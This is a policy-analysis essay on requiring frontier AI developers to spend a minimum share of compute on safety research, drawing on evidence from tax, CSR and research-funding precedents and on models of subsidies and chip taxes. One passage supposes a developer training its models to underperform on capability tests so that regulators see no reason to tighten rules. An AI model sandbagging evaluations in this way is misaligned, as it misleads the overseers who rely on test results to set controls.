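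How the developer reacts depends on its elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly its purchases respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, it cuts its purchases just enough to keep its spending constant. The table below illustrates how a 25 percent floor would affect a developer that initially has 100 units of compute and does no safety work. The elasticities are hypothetical because nobody has measured this for a frontier developer. The last column applies Gan's formula for 18 months of very fast progress to the result, assuming that capability research and customers lose compute in the same proportion.

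| Elasticity | Other compute | Safety compute | Total compute | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6 (down 13%) | 28.9 | 115.5 (up 15%) | 0.8 months |
| 1 | 75 (down 25%) | 25 | 100 (no change) | 1.7 months |
| 2 | 56.3 (down 44%) | 18.8 | 75 (down 25%) | 3.4 months |
| Any, if the chip supply is fixed | 75 (down 25%) | 25 | 100 (no change) | 1.7 months |

A developer that badly needs compute buys extra chips to offset the required safety share, so the rule produces more safety research and delays capability progress less than it would with a fixed chip supply. A developer that can manage with less compute buys fewer chips, so both safety and capability research get less compute than they would with a fixed supply.

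The last row is probably the best guide for the first year or so, because long contracts limit how quickly developers can change their supply. During that time, a floor would mainly change how they divide the chips they already have. If the whole industry's supply were fixed and every buyer had to meet the floor, elasticity would affect only the price of chips, which would rise by a third at an elasticity of 0.5 and fall by about 13 percent at an elasticity of 2.

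The calculation assumes that safety work is worth nothing to the developer. If the work returned half its cost, a 25 percent floor would raise the price of other compute by a sixth instead of a third. The developer therefore has a reason to fill the quota with safety work that also improves its products, which it was most likely to do anyway. It also has a reason to fill the quota with its least valuable compute. If the rule counts chip-hours, old chips count as much as new ones, and hours at night, when customer demand is low, count as much as peak hours.

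### Relabelling, and a tax threshold in China

Relabelling other work as safety work makes the quota even easier to meet. If the developer with 75 units for its own purposes and 25 for safety reclassifies 3 of the 75 as safety work, it reports 72 units of other work, which require 24 units of safety work. The 3 relabelled units count towards those 24, so the developer needs only 21 units of real safety work, four fewer than before.

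A developer can relabel compute without lying, because some of what it counts as capability research may be real safety work it already does. In the opening case, monitoring AI agents the way OpenAI does could use up to 8.3 of the 50 units of capability research. A developer that counted those units as safety work would meet about two-fifths of the required 20-point increase without changing anything.

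The best measurement of relabelling comes from Chinese manufacturing. Since 2008, Chinese firms that spend a large enough share of their sales on research have been able to apply for a corporate tax rate of 15 percent instead of 25. The threshold is 6 percent of sales for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large ones, and firms just below their threshold get no reduction.

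Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms qualified for a tax cut if their reported research passed a threshold that depended on their size. Firms of each size clustered just above their own threshold and not above the others. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low rates before 2008, began to cluster there only after the government abolished those rates. The team estimated that in 2011 the tax cut raised reported research near the thresholds by about 10 percent among small firms, 17 percent among medium-sized firms and 25 percent among large ones.

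Some of this increase was only a change in the accounts. Chinese firms record research under administrative expenses, next to items like travel and office equipment. At each threshold, the other administrative expenses suddenly drop. Among large firms the drop is 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research a firm needs to qualify. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimate that 24.2 percent of the research that firms reported was relabelled spending. Because that is a share of all reported research, relabelling may account for a larger share of the increase. But the estimate is too high if some firms really moved money from offices to laboratories, or started counting research they had previously overlooked.

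If AI developers relabelled at the same rate, a 25 percent floor would produce about 19 percentage points of real safety work. This figure gives a sense of scale but isn't a forecast, because the incentives differ. Chinese firms were pursuing an optional reward, and at least half of the large firms that could have responded chose not to. A frontier developer could not ignore a legal floor, so it would have a stronger motive to relabel. Its relabelling would also be easier to defend, because auditors would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research than to tell a hotel bill from a laboratory bill.

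Compliance would be easier to check in AI than in the Chinese tax scheme because a regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to check and could examine each one closely. Each Chinese firm that applied for the tax cut had to undergo a special audit, and Chen and colleagues argue that concentrating audits on fewer firms makes relabelling more costly.

### When the floor becomes a ceiling

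A legal minimum can also lead those already doing more to cut back. India's Companies Act of 2013 requires firms above a certain size to spend at least 2 percent of average profit on social causes or explain why they haven't. In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) collected spending figures for 55 of the country's 100 largest firms for the years before and after the rule took effect.

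| Spending before the rule | Firms | Average share of profit | Total spending, billion rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% → 1.5% | 14.1 → 22.6 |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% → 2.2% | 16.4 → 13.0 |

The ten generous firms had provided more than half of the money. Their cuts offset 40 percent of what the other firms added, so total spending still rose by about 16 percent.

The sample is small and has no comparison group, since the law applied to all the largest firms. High spenders might have drifted back towards the average anyway. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this by looking at firms that had spent between 1 and 2 percent. These firms were already at or above the typical level, so their spending should have fallen if drift were the cause, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points. After the rule, firms also moved from above and below to cluster at almost exactly 2 percent.

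One possible reason is reputation. A firm that gives 4 percent of its profit stands out when others give nothing. Once everyone gives 2 percent, it might have to give 8 to stand out as much, so it may decide the minimum is enough. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) quotes an executive at a large Indian conglomerate who said that giving had once built the company's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance". Another explanation is that the law gave firms a number to aim for.

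With so few frontier AI developers, one generous company could matter even more than India's ten did. If three developers of equal size devote 2, 5 and 13 percent of their compute to safety, and a 5 percent floor brings them all to 5 percent, total safety compute falls by a quarter. This is a concern for the AI Futures Project's trial floor, because Anthropic is already close to 5 percent and other developers may be above it. A 25 percent floor is probably higher than any developer's current share, so hardly any developer would lower its share to match it. It might still discourage a company from later going above 25 percent.

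A required minimum probably won't make a company abandon safety work that protects its own business. The company is more likely to drop work it does mainly to show that it is more responsible than its rivals.

India's rule was also much softer than a strict floor. Of the 53 largest firms with usable data, only about a third spent 2 percent or more, and nearly all the others gave an explanation, often an unconvincing one. A floor that didn't allow firms to explain instead of spending would raise spending further among the low spenders, but the high spenders would have the same reasons to cut back.

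Firms subject to the Indian law also became less likely to advertise, which suggests that some of them paid for social spending with money they would otherwise have used to win goodwill through advertising. A compute floor could similarly draw money away from safety measures that it doesn't count, such as safety researchers' salaries or protection against theft. Investors seem to have expected costs beyond the spending itself. When the government announced the rule in 2010, before it allowed firms to explain why they hadn't complied, affected firms just above the profit threshold lost about 3 percent of their market value relative to firms just below it. Dharmapala and Khanna roughly estimate that one percentage point of this loss came from the cost of complying and reporting.

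### What a reserved share has produced

The Human Genome Project is the closest precedent for reserving part of a large technical programme's budget to study its risks. James Watson, the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health, announced in 1988 that some of the budget would go to research on its ethical, legal and social effects. The share began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum in 1993.

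The rule has outlasted the project, which finished in 2003. According to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), the reserved share was $23.53 million in fiscal 2023. Here too, spending has stayed near the minimum. It was 5.1 to 5.4 percent of the institute's external research budget every year from 2018 to 2021.

Before the programme, policymakers had hardly any research on the social effects of a new technology to draw on. The money built a field that has since produced thousands of articles and books, and the programme has trained several generations of specialists. Dolan and colleagues credit this research with contributing to the 2008 US law against genetic discrimination, better consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data. It also informed a report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case that limited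 gene patents. *The expanding global genomics landscape*, a later review, describes the field as regularly informing policy. But nobody knows how much of this would have happened without the reserved money, and people have argued for thirty years about whether the research has, or should have, a direct effect on policy.

The programme also struggled to stay independent of the project that paid for it. Lori Andrews, who chaired its advisory group, later reported that Watson had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She resigned in protest in 1996 after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned book on behavioural genetics. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had to have limits. The group had ended its work by 1997.

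This precedent is very weak evidence on whether a safety floor slows progress. The ethics programme took money from the science but not its scarcest equipment, because legal scholars and philosophers did not need sequencing machines. AI safety researchers, however, need the same chips as other AI researchers. There was also little temptation to relabel scientific work as ethics research, because a study of insurance law is easy to tell apart from DNA sequencing, and the government agency dividing up the budget had no profits to protect.

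The lesson about control applies better to AI. Even with a guaranteed budget, the people running the main project could influence which questions the ethics researchers pursued. An AI developer that spends the reserved compute itself would have at least as much influence, and a commercial reason to avoid research that might delay its next model. Letting companies meet the floor by donating compute to outside nonprofits, as AI Futures Project suggests, would help, but less so if each company could choose only recipients it liked.

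### Why an auditor can't just look at the work

Safety research and capability research use the same chips, the same code and often the same experiments. If a team stops a model from faking the results of its programming tests, the model becomes both more honest and a better programmer. An auditor who examined the training run would see examples, scores and an improved model, and could reasonably put the work in either category.

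A regulator can't reliably tell whether research counts as safety work by asking about its purpose, because the developer knows far more about the research than the regulator does. The purpose can also change. A team studying why a model behaves badly may discover a cheaper way to train it.

AI Futures Project's publication rule is easier to audit because auditors can check whether the company has published the work. The rule would exempt some material, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more in a particular case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the company still published any capability gains.

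### How far publication removes the motive

Suppose a new training method is worth 100 to a developer that keeps it secret, and 70 of that comes from being ahead of its rivals. If the developer has to publish the method, it is worth only 30. AI Futures Project relies on this loss of value to deter developers from using the reserved compute for capability research.

The difference may not be enough, because the developer can't honestly use the reserved compute for secret work and so must choose between published capability research and published safety research. If published capability research is worth 30 to the company and published safety research only 10, it still prefers capability research. Publication fully removes the motive to choose capability research only if a published result helps rivals so much that the developer would be better off doing safety work.

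How much of a discovery's value its developer keeps after publication probably varies. A simple trick that every rival can copy within a week may lose almost all its value to the developer, while a method that depends on the developer's own models, data or experience may keep most of it. A developer also keeps more of the value if it is allowed to publish six months late, because it can use the discovery alone in the meantime.

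If several developers put their reserved compute into published capability research, frontier progress might even speed up, because each could build on the others' results instead of repeating their experiments. AI Futures Project's plan to test a small floor before raising it is therefore essential to the scheme. But the test needs good measures of both safety and capability progress, and developers might try to interfere with the test. For example, a company could train its models to do badly on capability tests so that the regulator sees no reason to tighten the rules. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and using AI systems to review the company's research.

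Companies may keep their best methods out of the reserved research, and publication reveals the methods they do use to everyone, including developers abroad. AI Futures Project considers such leaks harder to justify when one country acts alone than when several have agreed to share their research. That depends partly on whether foreign companies would have stolen the methods anyway. Publishing some safety results, such as a reliable way to get round a model's refusals, could cause harm, so any publication rule needs exceptions. The more exceptions it has, the more the regulator depends on auditors' judgement, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

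### Auditors with access to the company

Auditors' access can vary widely. With the least access, they read only what the company has published. With more, they can ask the company a set of questions, as METR did for its report on frontier risks, or use the same internal systems as employees, as METR has done at Anthropic. An auditor who works inside the company can also see what people are planning and ask why a project changed direction.

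A developer could meet a safety floor by relabelling capability work as safety work, and its spreadsheets may not show this. A project file labelled "safety" proves little. Messages in which managers discuss how the project will improve the next product are better evidence, and so is a capability team that starts using the project's results the following week. An embedded auditor could find either, although a careful company could avoid discussing its product plans for the project in writing.

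Employees can also provide evidence of whether a company is complying. AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how companies allocate compute, if the penalties were harsh. A large relabelling scheme would need many researchers to cooperate, and some might object. But they are less likely to notice a slow change in what the company counts as safety.

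Penalties have to be large because relabelling can save a developer so much money. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Relabelling 5 percent of that would have freed roughly $450 million of compute for other work. If auditors caught one such scheme in four, the fine would have to exceed about $1.8 billion to make relabelling unprofitable. Under India's law, by contrast, a firm that neither spends the money nor explains why faces a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each day after that, which adds up to less than $6,000 a year at the exchange rate Dharmapala and Khanna use.

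The government could certify private auditors, like the bodies that accredit colleges or inspect ships, or do the audits itself. Creating a new agency with the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress. AI Futures Project also suggests using AI systems as auditors. A regulator could have an AI auditor read confidential records and give its verdict, then erase its memory, which is impossible with a human auditor. The regulator and the developer would still have to trust whoever built the system.

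### What cloud providers and chips can reveal

Chinese tax records suggest that companies can more easily falsify figures that outsiders can't check. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms understated their sales to reach the research threshold. The tax authority holds invoices from each firm's trading partners, so it can expose false sales figures and invented purchases relatively easily. Firms instead relabelled expenses within their own accounts, where no outsider had a matching record.

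Outsiders can likewise know how much compute a developer has, but usually only the developer knows what it is used for. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways for outsiders to track compute. Cloud providers could report how much their customers use for training, and governments could keep an international register of AI chips. Monitoring could also reveal limited facts about the work running on the chips without exposing its contents.

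| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | How many chips a developer rents and for how long | The purpose of the work, or chips the developer owns |
| Chip register | Who holds the chips | What they are doing |
| Monitoring of workloads or network traffic | Broad uses, such as serving customers or training | Whether a training run is safety research |
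| Embedded auditors | Plans, code and internal discussions | Intentions that nobody has recorded |

Reports from cloud providers and a chip register are most useful for checking a developer's total compute. Under a 25 percent floor, a developer that hides 20 of its 100 units of compute has to devote only 20 units to safety instead of 25, without relabelling any projects. These records would make hiding compute difficult, at least for large clusters.

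They can also help to enforce a minimum for customer inference, because serving millions of users produces a different pattern of traffic than a large training run does. But a company could still cheat by having a friendly customer use its models to generate training data and send the data back. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. A safety floor that counts donated compute would need a similar safeguard, to stop a nonprofit from doing useful capability work for its donor.

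Closer monitoring has its own risks, since a device that reads a data centre's network traffic might expose customers' conversations as well as the developer's secrets. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls and developing methods that protect privacy. AI Futures Project mentions two possibilities. A protected part of the hardware could certify which program it ran, or the company could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement about its computing is true without revealing the underlying data. AI Futures Project expects both to be hard to defeat without physically tampering with the equipment.

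Neither would remove the need to judge the research. A perfect certificate could prove that a particular program ran on 10,000 chips for three weeks, but somebody would still have to decide whether the program was for safety.

### Measurements that could expose a false report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research, including the distribution of compute across research activities. They think companies could track this distribution fairly easily, but note that someone still has to develop systems to classify how companies use their compute. A safety floor depends on that classification.

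Several of their other measures could serve as cross-checks. Companies could track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes to compute. If a developer reported five times as much safety compute as last year but its researchers spent no more time on safety, that would look suspicious. AI agents might be doing the extra research, but then compute should have risen as a share of safety spending, and the agents should have left records of their experiments for auditors to read.

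A regulator could also compare how quickly safety and capability research are improving. Chan and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on tasks from both, and surveying staff on different teams about how much AI speeds up their work. If the floor had really increased safety research, these measures might show safety teams getting more help from AI. That would not prove the increase, because the tests cover only part of real research and people may misjudge their own productivity.

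The confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend might produce only industry-wide totals, which would protect commercial secrets and still show whether safety work was growing. To enforce a quota, however, the regulator would need each company's own figures, even if the public saw only the total. For example, if three equally large developers devote 40, 25 and 10 percent of their compute to safety, they meet a 25 percent floor on average, although the third is far below it.

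## Do subsidies and taxes do better than quotas?

A quota makes a developer's other compute more expensive. A subsidy for safety research makes that research cheaper without changing other prices. If the government pays a quarter of the cost, a developer whose demand for safety compute has an elasticity of 1 buys a third more of it, so the developer in the opening case goes from 5 units to 6.7. To raise that to 25 units, the government would have to pay 80 percent of the cost, or about 55 percent if the elasticity were 2. These elasticities are again hypothetical.

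If the developer can rent more chips, it adds the safety work and keeps its 95 other units, so total research grows and frontier progress does not slow. If chips are scarce, the subsidised work uses chips that would have gone to research and customers, much as under a quota.

A general compute subsidy, such as a tax break for data centres, lets the developer use the cheaper chips for anything, so some of the saving will almost certainly go to capability research.

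### When compute gets cheaper for everyone

Whether cheaper compute makes AI safer depends on how much harder stronger systems are to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this as a race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. When θ = 0, performance doesn't affect safety.

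A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The odds that it does not cause a disaster are s to 1, so at s = 9 it has a 10 percent chance of causing one. The winner gets a prize, but if any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a loss.

When developers are identical, a higher compute price raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose cheaper chips lead a developer to double both kinds of compute. Its safety odds then change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. At θ = 0.5 the doubling improves the odds by 19 percent, and at θ = 2 it worsens them by 29 percent, because the harm from the extra performance outweighs the benefit of the extra safety work.

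The table applies these equations to two identical developers, each starting with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, and each developer's loss from a disaster equals half the value of the prize. These starting values are illustrative and do not come from Jensen and colleagues.

| Price change | θ | Capability compute | Safety compute | Chance of disaster |
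|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | either | no change | no change | 19.0% |
| All compute at half price | 0.5 | +110% | +84% | 17.2% |
| All compute at half price | 2 | +53% | +109% | 20.0% |
| Safety compute at half price | 0.5 | +9% | +68% | 15.5% |
| Safety compute at half price | 2 | +28% | +90% | 17.8% |
| All compute at double price | 0.5 | −53% | −46% | 21.0% |
| All compute at double price | 2 | −36% | −53% | 17.8% |
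| Capability compute at double price | 0.5 | −48% | −8% | 17.2% |
| Capability compute at double price | 2 | −20% | −11% | 16.5% |

The effect of changing the price of all compute depends on θ, which is uncertain. Halving the price lowers the risk slightly in one case and raises it in the other, even though safety compute more than doubles in the second case. A subsidy for safety compute alone lowers the risk in both cases. It also increases capability research, because developers compete harder for a prize that a disaster is less likely to destroy.

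A tax on capability compute alone also lowers the risk in both cases. Developers do slightly less safety research, but their systems end up weaker, and weaker systems are easier to make safe.

No one knows θ for the dangers that matter most. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, which suggests that θ is low. But that study measured everyday behaviour, and Ren and colleagues found that more capable models do worse on some safety benchmarks, such as those for knowledge useful for biological weapons.

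A safety subsidy also leaves the reward for being first unchanged. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that safety audits do not slow a race if each developer can still choose how much capability research to do. The audits can lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but developers still gain as much from speed. The same reasoning applies to a subsidy, so it suits people who want more safety at the same pace but not those who want the race to slow down.

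### Helping only one developer

A compute subsidy for a single developer, perhaps the one the government trusts most, can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on its size. In the same example with θ = 2, halving that developer's compute price raises the chance from 19.0 to 19.4 percent, while a 99 percent discount lowers it to about 17 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that the risk approaches zero as the price approaches zero.

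A developer that gets a small discount on compute still faces a serious rival, so it spends part of the saving on performance, and its system becomes harder to make safe. If the discount is enormous, the rival can hardly compete, so the developer no longer has to worry much about losing and can put its cheap compute into safety.

This recommendation is not very practical. In the example, the rival still wins about one race in four at a 99 percent discount, so making the leader secure would take an even larger subsidy. The result also assumes that a better system doesn't increase the prize. A developer that earns more from a stronger system has a reason to keep improving it even without a rival.

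Choosing which developer to subsidize is also hard. If performance makes safety much harder, a moderate subsidy does less damage when it goes to the more productive developer, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on that developer. At the highest values of θ, it is better to give no subsidy. If performance hardly affects safety and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the one that is behind, because a developer that falls far behind starts cutting corners on safety.

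Helping the more careful developer doesn't reliably work either. It works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. But if the careful developer is careful because it would lose more in a disaster, subsidising its reckless rival is often better. The reckless developer races less hard when it is ahead, and the careful one cuts fewer corners when it is behind.

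The model assumes a fixed number of developers, so it leaves out how subsidies and taxes could change that number. Subsidies that make compute cheaper could bring in new developers, each with its own chance of causing a disaster, while taxes that make it more expensive could drive out the smallest. A very large subsidy might also lead the rival to quit, and the model doesn't cover what happens after that.

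In the model, developers also choose their spending once, know one another's beliefs, and buy only compute. The equations are too complicated to solve in general, so Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at a finite set of values. The claims held at all of those values, but some could fail at others.

### What customers will pay for

Developers have some reason to invest in safety even when no government requires it, because their customers lose money when a model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a safer model or train the model further itself.

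The provider chooses its safety investment first. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. The firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to outcompete the others.

The provider may invest too little in safety. Suppose extra safety training costs it 30 and is worth 10 to each of five firms, so the industry would gain 20. If bargaining gives the provider only half of the 50 in benefits, it receives 25 and loses 5. The firms would be willing to pay it more as a group, but each negotiates alone. The provider invests more if it charges a flat subscription instead of a price per token (the unit of text that a model processes), because it then keeps more of the benefit.

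A subsidy to the provider sometimes doesn't increase the total amount of safety training. Suppose each firm wants a total of 100 units and the provider supplies 40, so the firm adds 60. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 70, the firm adds only 30 and the total is still 100. The subsidy saves the firms money but doesn't make their models safer. To raise the total, the government would have to subsidise the firms' own safety training or pay the provider to supply more than 100 units.

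Tsoy also considers fines for accidents and a legal minimum for safety. Both can increase investment without a public subsidy, but they reduce profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly, and a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both investment and profits but require public money, part of which the government could recover by taxing the companies that benefit.

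A badly designed minimum might reduce safety. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) finds that a company developing a base model can do less safety work if it knows the law will make its customers fix the problems. This doesn't happen in Tsoy's model, where firms compete and bargain over fees. The disagreement is a reason to put a minimum on the frontier developer itself, not only on the businesses that use its models.

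All of this concerns ordinary accidents, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay to avoid an embarrassing chatbot, but it has little reason to pay for research into whether a model three generations ahead might escape human control. A subsidy, like a floor, therefore adds most when it funds work that no customer would buy.

### Penalties can slow harmless work

A tax or fine can also discourage risks that are worth taking. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier model as evidence that taxes can overregulate AI while subsidies do not. But that model, from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), covers penalties and rewards that developers give each other, such as reporting a rival's misconduct or sharing staff with a careful competitor. A penalty slows the other developer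 down and a reward speeds it up, and either one also slows the developer that gives it.

Careless developers in this model move faster but may suffer a disaster. If carelessness makes them 1.5 times as fast, the group is better off with everyone careful once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 percent. But careless developers still win often enough for others to copy them until the risk reaches 78 percent. Incentives are therefore useful when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, the group is better off accepting the risk.

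Han and colleagues find that when the risk is in the middle range, penalties usually reduce careless development more than rewards do. But strong penalties that cost little to impose also reduce it when the risk is below 33 percent, where the gain in speed is worth the danger. Rewards do not have this effect at low risk. The researchers recommend rewards while the risk is unclear, and say penalties may be more effective once it is known to be high.

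The low-risk result depends on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the gains of the developer that took the risk but doesn't harm people outside the race. If it did harm them, the level of risk worth accepting would be much lower, and a penalty that looks excessive in the model might be justified.

A single tax rate may also work less well for some developers than for others. Gan cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A developer that considers a catastrophe almost impossible may pay the tax and continue as before. A quota at least requires it to do some safety work, whatever it believes.

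### A tax credit for safety research

The most concrete subsidy proposal comes from a US advocacy group. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give frontier developers a 25 percent tax credit for qualifying research. To claim it, a developer would have to:

- spend more on such research than it did the previous year
- publish the findings, with redactions where security requires them
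- maintain a public policy on how it will handle the risks of more capable models

The credit would expire after ten years, which would force Congress to review it. The Treasury and the tax authority would run it and could consult other agencies on which research should count.

Eight areas of research qualify for the credit. Four of them are clearly related to severe risks: alignment, reliability, security against attacks, and methods for understanding models. The others are governance, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. Much of the work on collaboration could be ordinary product development. A company that makes its assistant easier to work with would improve its product and might also collect the credit, so companies would be at least as tempted to relabel product work as safety work as they would be under a quota.

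It is unclear how much the 25 percent credit would save a developer. In *The Case For AI Security Tax Incentives & How They Could Work*, Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research spending. Haykel treats a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the 21 percent US corporate tax rate, the exemption saves the developer $2.1 million, about 5 percent of its research spending. An ordinary tax credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill.

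A developer that makes a loss owes no income tax, so it gains nothing from either version that year. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays the developer directly, or letting the developer sell the credit to another company.

The baseline rule is meant to stop the government from paying for research that would have happened anyway, but in Haykel's example the credit applies to all qualifying research, not just the increase. If the developer also spent $40 million last year, it gets nothing for spending the same again and about $10 million for spending slightly more. Its cheapest strategy is to increase its research by a tiny amount every year. With a 1 percent increase, the government would pay $10.1 million for $400,000 of additional research.

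Paying only for the increase would fix that but create another problem. Spending an extra $1 million this year would earn a credit of $250,000, but it would also raise next year's baseline by $1 million. A developer that planned to keep expanding would then lose $250,000 of credit next year, so it would gain only the use of the money for a year.

For frontier developers, a baseline in dollars may hardly matter. A developer growing as fast as Anthropic could keep safety at the same share of its compute, or even halve that share, and still easily exceed the previous year's safety spending. A baseline set as a share of compute or of the research budget would better test whether the credit had changed anything.

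### A tax on AI chips

A chip tax could fund a subsidy with money from the AI industry. The economist Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and spend the revenue on safety research. Jones doesn't work out the tax, but tries to calculate how much spending to reduce the risk would be worthwhile.

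US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones combines this with assumptions about how much spending could reduce the risk. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, even though Jones gives no weight to future generations. It is at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

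In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones put 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is about 17 times Anthropic's annual compute spending, at its rate in the first half of 2026. A chip tax could hardly raise that much from frontier developers, and safety researchers could hardly spend it well. Jones's figure is best read as evidence that cost alone is a poor reason to reject a much smaller programme. Raising the safety share of compute by 20 percentage points at a company of Anthropic's size would cost about $3.6 billion a year.

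A tax on every chip would affect many buyers besides frontier developers. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that such a tax would raise the cost of all productive uses of computing, and quotes a Brookings study that compares it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* suggests that compute may deserve a subsidy, because chipmakers learn by producing. Today's purchases therefore make future chips cheaper for everyone, a benefit that no single buyer takes into account.

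These are good objections to a tax on all computing, but they are weaker against a tax on the capability research of a few frontier developers, which a hospital running an existing model would not pay. Auditors would still have to classify the developers' compute, as they would under a quota. The government could collect a tax on all chips without classifying compute, but it would have to decide what counts as safety research when it spent the money.

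Tax revenue could also pay for auditors or for university and nonprofit researchers, who have no product launch to protect, instead of going back to the developers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a steady source of money for AI oversight among its three main reasons for taxing the industry. It also warns that a careless tax could invite gaming or fall on the wrong people. The American proposals it describes have mostly had other purposes. Senator Mark Kelly's fund, for example, would support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair.

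### Does new research displace other research?

The case for subsidies assumes that they add safety research without taking much from other work. Economists have debated the same assumption about clean energy. As VoxEU's *Where does energy R&D come from?* explains, one well-known climate model assumes a fixed supply of researchers, so each one who moves to clean energy leaves some other project. Another model treats energy research and other research as complements, so neither displaces the other. Policy has a much stronger effect in the second model.

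To see which assumption was closer to the truth, Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, matched companies' patents to their financial records. They found that alternative energy companies patented less in other fields when they patented more in alternative energy, but they didn't find this pattern among car companies.

A frontier developer may be able to raise money for extra work as easily as a large car company, but it depends on a few scarce resources, as a specialised energy company does. For the first year or so, while long contracts limit the supply of chips, AI probably resembles the model with a fixed number of researchers. Displacement should fall as new data centres open.

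Displacement can also be worthwhile. Popp and Newell found that later patents cited alternative energy patents more often than the same companies' other patents, and across a wider range of technologies, which suggests the alternative energy patents were more useful to society. If safety research is similarly valuable, moving compute to it could be a good choice even if total research doesn't grow. But patent citations are a rough measure, and much safety research would never appear in a patent.

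Europe's carbon market provides evidence on pricing harm instead of subsidising the remedy. Companies in the market need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, which gives them a reason to invent cleaner methods. Calel and Dechezlepretre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, estimated the market's effect on patenting using the rules that decide which industrial sites it covers. The market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10 percent and did not reduce their other patenting.

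Because regulated companies account for a small part of low-carbon patents, Europe's total rose by only about 1 percent. The market had no detectable effect on companies outside it. So a price can encourage new research without displacing other work, at least when the increase is modest. Raising a safety share from 5 to 25 percent is a fivefold increase, and this evidence is a weak guide to a change that large. The regulated companies could also expand their research by hiring engineers, while AI developers need chips that are in short supply.

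### Reaching the same share by three routes

A funded tax combines a charge on ordinary compute with a subsidy for safety compute. The table compares it with a quota and with subsidies paid from general taxation. It starts from the opening case of 5 units of safety compute and 95 of everything else, and assumes an elasticity of 1 for both. The delays come from Gan's formula, again with capability research and customers losing the same proportion of compute.

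| Policy | Who pays | Safety compute | Other compute | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% quota | Developer and its customers | 25 | 75 | 1.4 months |
| 27% tax on other compute, funding an 80% safety subsidy | Developer and its customers | 25 | 75 | 1.4 months |
| 80% safety subsidy, chips available | Taxpayers | 25 | 95 | none |
| 80% safety subsidy, chip supply fixed | Taxpayers | 20.8 | 79.2 | 1.0 month |
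| 25% safety subsidy, chips available | Taxpayers | 6.7 | 95 | none |

The quota and the funded tax have the same effect because a quota acts as both a tax and a subsidy. It charges the developer for ordinary compute and makes it spend the proceeds on safety. The subsidy from general taxation avoids the delay only if the developer can get 20 more units of chips. If the whole industry's supply is fixed, the subsidy raises chip prices by 20 percent, and much of the public money goes to chip suppliers.

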